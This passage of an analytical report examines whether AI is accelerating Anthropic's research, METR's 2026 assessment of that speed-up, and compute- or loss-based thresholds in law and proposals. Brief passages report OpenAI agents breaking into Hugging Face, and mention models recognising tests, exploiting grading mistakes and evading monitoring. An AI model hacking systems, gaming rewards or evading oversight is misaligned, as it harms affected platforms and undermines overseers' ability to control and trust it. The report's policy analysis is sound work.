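These errors would largely cancel if Anthropic measured current growth by the same method as past growth, since the same mistake would affect both. But the company had no way to measure the post-training factor, which was part of the threshold. In the same document, it tracked that factor only by how much time had passed.

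The formula also combines AI's contribution with growth in hardware. A company that trained with 120 times as much compute as the year before would reach 1,000-fold growth even if its software improved at the usual pace. Such a jump is unlikely, but a smaller one would still bring the company closer to the threshold without any help from AI. If compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year, doubling the overall pace would require the yearly software gain to rise from 8.4-fold to about 300-fold, which is 2.7 times as many orders of magnitude.

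The same growth rates suggest that the fourfold threshold seldom mattered. Without post-training improvements, which the threshold excluded, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, so a fourfold increase takes almost seven months. If growth is steady, the six-month limit comes first.

### From effective compute to a rate of capability progress

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and introduced Risk Reports covering all its deployed models. For AI research, the new version kept the idea of compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers noted that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace of progress. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities. Doubling that pace is harder than doubling productivity, since even very productive researchers need compute to test their ideas.

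Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the two conditions in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. The first condition is now harder to meet because the baseline is the fastest earlier rate instead of an average.

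Anthropic can measure this pace with the AECI, its version of the ECI. The pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year at Claude Opus 4.5, a ratio of 1.9 regardless of how much compute a point represents. To apply the 2025 threshold, an analyst would first have to convert the 28.8 points into effective compute. If AECI points represented the same amount of compute as public ECI points, the result would be about 80-fold growth a year at the Llama 2 rate, which is below the 1,000-fold threshold, or about 4,000-fold at the Llama 3.1 rate, which is above it.

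The index also reflects post-training, so the new threshold doesn't require a separate estimate of its effect. But comparing two rates assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress at every level of the scale, and the result still depends on the choice of benchmarks.

### METR's assessment

In a May review, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, partly because of problems with a staff survey's sample size and questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

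METR published that review on 5 November 2026, along with the results of a deeper investigation. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on staffing, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models. The team also studied staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

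The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty as roughly 1.3- to 3-fold. The exact figure depends on which models and methods the analyst uses:

| Source of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
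| Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5-fold |
| Anthropic's report on a Haiku model | 1.7-fold |
| METR, including unreleased Anthropic models | 1.9-fold |
| METR, using other analyses of the benchmarks | 1.1- to 2.9-fold |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4-fold |

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding is narrower, because much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

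The public models could also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. METR's unreleased models are evidence against a jump alone. But the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump combined with a pace 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public models and score within two points of them. If they are other versions of the same models, as dprkay suspects, they add little independent evidence of a trend.

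The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can check little of this reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

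Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of progress. She estimates that software would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, in line with the 2.7 implied by Anthropic's 2025 figures. In a simple model where labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. She raises the estimate to about 10 because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out.

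Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up, close to Cotra's figure. The agreement is only weak evidence, because METR warned in May that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI caused the faster progress, so it can't confirm that AI did.

### What else could have caused the speed-up?

In late November, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that METR's attribution leaves out compute for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also use compute to test their ideas. If AI makes them more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

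software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose software progress becomes 2.7 times as fast. If research compute did not change, labour would have to become about 6 times as productive. If both inputs grew together, each would need to grow only 2.7-fold, and labour would account for 55% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions gives 44% for AI and 36% for research compute, which matches Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

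His argument depends on whether Anthropic really increased research compute that much. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, but a total for all uses doesn't show how much went to experiments. Steady fourfold annual growth also can't explain an acceleration, because it would have contributed to the earlier pace too. Research compute would need to have grown faster than before, perhaps because Anthropic moved chips from other work.

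The share of progress to credit to AI also depends on the question. If Anthropic moved chips to experiments only because AI had made researchers more productive, then without AI it would have lost both the productivity gain and the progress from the extra chips, so METR's higher figure could still be correct. But if a government wanted to know whether limiting research compute would slow Anthropic down, Tadepalli's split would be more useful. He argues that his result favours such limits.

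The difference could also affect whether Anthropic meets its own threshold. AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast if it accounts for 80% of a doubling, and about 1.4 times as fast if it accounts for 44%. Both are below 2, but Anthropic requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling, and Cotra thinks the company has already crossed the threshold.

Another possible cause, suggested by nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025. It also fits the drop to a 1.4-fold speed-up when METR included other developers, although the same drop could occur if AI had sped up research mainly at Anthropic.

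OpenAI's public scores showed no second acceleration in the first half of 2026, even though its researchers also use AI. This is only weak evidence for nostalgebraist's explanation, because the public scores leave out unreleased models and the AECI uses a different scale.

A continued fast pace wouldn't show that AI's help with research had increased. Epoch AI found a two- to threefold faster pace for reasoning models, which suggests that reinforcement learning could produce a lasting acceleration of the size METR measured without any such increase.

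Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that reinforcement learning made some of the recent progress easier. He thinks this should also raise estimates of how much AI progress could accelerate itself, since the same research effort now brings larger gains. Someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should raise that estimate more, because the faster progress must have some other source. But Davidson thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could later limit progress, and that algorithms might improve more slowly if training runs stopped growing.

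### Meeting the threshold on expected progress

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The July policy allows this because either observed or expected progress is enough. Anthropic could therefore acknowledge meeting the threshold without endorsing Cotra's view that the progress already observed was sufficient.

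A forecast can give earlier warning than a measurement, but outsiders are even less able to check it. They would need to know how capable Anthropic expects its next models to be and how much of the improvement it attributes to AI. The AECI helps only with the first, because the same doubling could come from AI doing more of the research or from a company buying more chips for experiments.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes separate measures of how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Compute figures from before and after October 2025 would test Tadepalli's explanation. If the compute for experiments grew no faster after that date than before, it could not have caused the acceleration. These measures wouldn't test nostalgebraist's explanation, because reinforcement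 learning could make research more productive without changing how much of it AI performs.

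## Can a legal threshold or a shared limit rest on one number?

Anthropic dropped its fourfold trigger, but the European Union and California still use a single figure, training compute, to decide which AI models are subject to special safety rules. They count the operations a developer carries out, without adjusting for how efficient its methods are. This avoids disputes about measuring effective compute, but a fixed threshold becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do as methods improve.

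### Why laws count physical operations

A developer can calculate training compute before it starts training. A model with 200 billion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6ND formula. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶.

An auditor can also check a FLOP count without learning how the training method works. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, then 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A run that large leaves rental bills and electricity records. To check effective compute, the auditor would also need the developer's scaling curves, which are trade secrets, and would have to agree with the developer on a reference algorithm.

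### What the thresholds trigger

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses systemic risk. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, imposes lighter duties above a higher threshold.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations |
| Duties | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish a transparency report for each new model, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers |
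| Extra duties for large developers | None | With revenue above $500 million: publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks from internal use |
| Training that counts | Everything meant to improve the model before release, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | The original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

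Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally counts as a developer in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

The compute used in distillation is harder to count. In the earlier example, a developer trains a new model on one in a hundred of the solutions another model writes. Training takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and writing the kept solutions takes 2 × 10²⁴, for a total of 8 × 10²⁴, just under the EU threshold. Writing all the solutions, including the rejected ones, takes 20 times the threshold. The new model's legal status therefore depends on whether the compute spent on rejected solutions counts.

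SB 53's definition mentions neither synthetic data nor distillation, so a developer could argue that only the 6 × 10²⁴ operations count in California. But a bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, if the compute to produce it cost more than $5 million.

### Frontier models below the California threshold

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked on the 2020 scaling laws, said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and some had taken far less compute than that, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figure includes post-training.

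McCandlish didn't say which models he meant. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public information, replied to backslashN that some Opus models are probably below 10²⁶ FLOP, while the larger Mythos and Fable models may be above it. Nesov had earlier estimated 3 × 10²⁶ for Opus, assuming that Anthropic trained with 8-bit numbers. Chips usually carry out 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the same chips running for the same time can produce very different operation counts depending on the number format.

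The threshold may already have mattered. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the attack, and McCandlish blames the law's reliance on compute.

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP. That month it also called for governments to have the power to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently, though he has no access to the other developers' figures.

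The technology investor David Sacks thinks a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is too low. He objected in a post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that a draft federal bill with this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He and McCandlish could both be right. A startup that trains with 10²³ FLOP now would cross 10²⁵ in about three years if its compute grew fivefold a year, as frontier training compute has. Over the same period, better methods would let models below the threshold become far more capable.

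### How fast does a fixed threshold lose its meaning?

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶/gᵗ FLOP after t years. The table gives the compute needed to match a model that only just reached the threshold at the start.

| Years later | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Efficiency grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
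| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 10²¹ |

Lowering a threshold tenfold, as Anthropic recommends, offsets 2.1 years of progress at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate. Suppose a model had just reached SB 53's threshold when California enacted the law in September 2025. By December 2026, a developer could match it with about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the slower rate or 7 × 10²⁴ at the faster one. At the faster rate, even a tenfold lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, would now miss the newer model.

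The lower rows are less reliable because they assume that methods save the same share of compute in small runs as in large ones. If the savings shrink at smaller scales, as the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs does, the threshold loses its meaning more slowly than those rows show. But distillation could make it lose its meaning faster, because a company staying below the threshold can learn from the leaders' models. Scher's overall estimate for this kind of catch-up was 20-fold a year.

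International agreements that rely on monitoring compute have the same problem. Under a proposal called Plan A, developers would publish their algorithmic advances, and inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. backslashN worries that clusters too small to monitor could soon train dangerous models, or already can.

Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, repeating it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. Both figures are guesses, and if efficiency improves tenfold a year, the requirement would fall to 10²⁵ FLOP within another year.

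### Why not adjust the threshold for efficiency?

A legislature could instead set a threshold in effective compute, such as 10²⁶ FLOP by the standards of 2025. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If methods have become three times as efficient, the model's effective compute is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the law doesn't apply. If they have become ten times as efficient, it is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the law applies. The company and the regulator could each cite published research for a different estimate.

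They would also have to agree on how to match models. DeepSeek-R1's gain over V3 is exactly 1 on pretraining loss but between 2.7 and 6.7 on the ECI, so the choice of measure alone could decide whether a model is above the threshold. The developer would hold most of the evidence and would have a reason to report the smallest gain it could defend.

Lowering the physical threshold from time to time is simpler, because the regulator chooses one number for everyone and doesn't have to estimate any company's efficiency. The EU AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold in response to algorithmic improvements. SB 53 has California's Department of Technology recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Regulators would still argue about the rate of progress, but a threshold set three times too high would be only a year out of date at the slower rate and about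 six months at the faster one.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a different kind of limit, based mainly on pretraining loss. As Davidmanheim quotes the proposal, they would commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought. Further limits would follow.

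Pachocki singled out the window between 0.70 and 0.68 in log-perplexity, though he didn't say where the first limit should be. He expects models in that window to gain new abilities and to recognize more often that someone is testing them. He also expects current methods of checking their alignment to become less reliable. At the 2026 pace that METR researchers found in OpenAI's data, the company would go from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. At the earlier pace, it would take almost three years.

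A limit on loss stays meaningful as pretraining becomes more efficient, because a better algorithm lowers the loss directly and nobody has to estimate an efficiency factor. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers perplexity to raw compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

Kaplan objects that a loss limit would leave reinforcement learning unrestricted. Ivanov finds that about half of the progress in open-weight models happened at constant loss. He concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if his result applies to closed models too. But his data come from a period without a cap, and developers under a cap would probably put more effort into post-training.

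Developers could also manipulate the number. According to oaoage's summary of Kaplan's article, the mix of training data and the format of the test can both shift it. Under a cap, a developer would want its loss to look high. Suppose it made a model worse at predicting one token in every hundred, adding 5 to the loss on each such token. The average loss would rise by 0.05, more than twice the width of Pachocki's window. If those tokens were unimportant, such as odd spacing, the model would be just as useful. Davidmanheim still thinks pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most other measures, unless a developer sabotages it on purpose. Inspectors could catch some manipulation by measuring the loss on their own unpublished text.

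Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on loss could make development more dangerous by pushing companies toward reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. For instance, it rewards results, so a model can learn to exploit mistakes in the grading.

Zach Stein-Perlman noted in a comment on Davidmanheim's post that companies could also use the waiting time to develop better training methods, so progress might jump once the limit was lifted. He prefers capping compute or delaying deployment to limiting how capable a new model can be.

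### What would several measures cost?

Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki also wanted to use more than one measure, with limits based on "perplexity and other measurements," so the two differ mainly on how much weight to give loss.

Using several measures would detect gains that don't show up in loss, but it requires a rule for combining them. Suppose there are three independent measures, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real danger. If one alarm is enough to stop development, the chance of stopping it unnecessarily is 27%. If all three alarms are required, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance of missing a real danger rises to 27%.

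Capability tests are also getting harder to build. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this includes tests of the abilities that matter most to AI research. Test results could also become less trustworthy if models recognize that they are being tested.

Capability tests also require an existing model, whereas a developer can calculate compute in advance. Tests tied to a public release would come even later. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, describes three unreleased models in Anthropic's data, from August, September and November, the last of which scored well above the company's best public model.

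Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify its measurements of AI research, oversight and compute use. The evaluators would need deep access to the company, and their work would cost much more than checking a FLOP count. Disclosure also helps competitors, as Pachocki and McCandlish acknowledge.

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) suggests limiting the compute that a company uses to improve AI capabilities. The limit would cover experiments and reinforcement learning as well as the largest training run, and it wouldn't depend on capability tests. But regulators would have to decide which work counts, and companies would have a reason to relabel capabilities research as safety or product work. Counting all work would prevent relabeling but would also restrict safety research. Westover and Sheffield exempt some activities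 but would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress.

### One number as a first filter

A single number is easiest to defend as an inexpensive way to choose which models to test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)*, which experts prepared before SB 53, favours combining training compute with other measures. If compute only decides who has to run tests, setting the threshold too low makes some companies run unnecessary tests, while setting it too high lets a dangerous model escape scrutiny. The threshold should therefore be low, and the duties it triggers should be light. Heavier restrictions can then depend on the test results.

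Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold using other evidence, such as benchmark results or the number of users. In California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 2026) proposes more direct oversight, including independent testing throughout training and deployment and a power to cap AI that designs its own successors.

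A compute filter works best for large new models built from scratch, since the developer can calculate the training compute in advance and has trouble hiding the chips. It works badly for a small distilled model, or for an older model that becomes more capable with new scaffolding. The findings in SB 53 cover part of this problem, stating that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic risks, and that further legislation may then be needed.

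Regulators also can't tell from the number which of two models above the threshold is more dangerous, or how much training a developer can safely add. They would need that information to set a cap, so a number accurate enough to select models for testing may still be too crude for deciding when development should stop. Regulators could keep the threshold useful for selecting models by also testing a sample of models below it and lowering it when one turns out to be dangerous.
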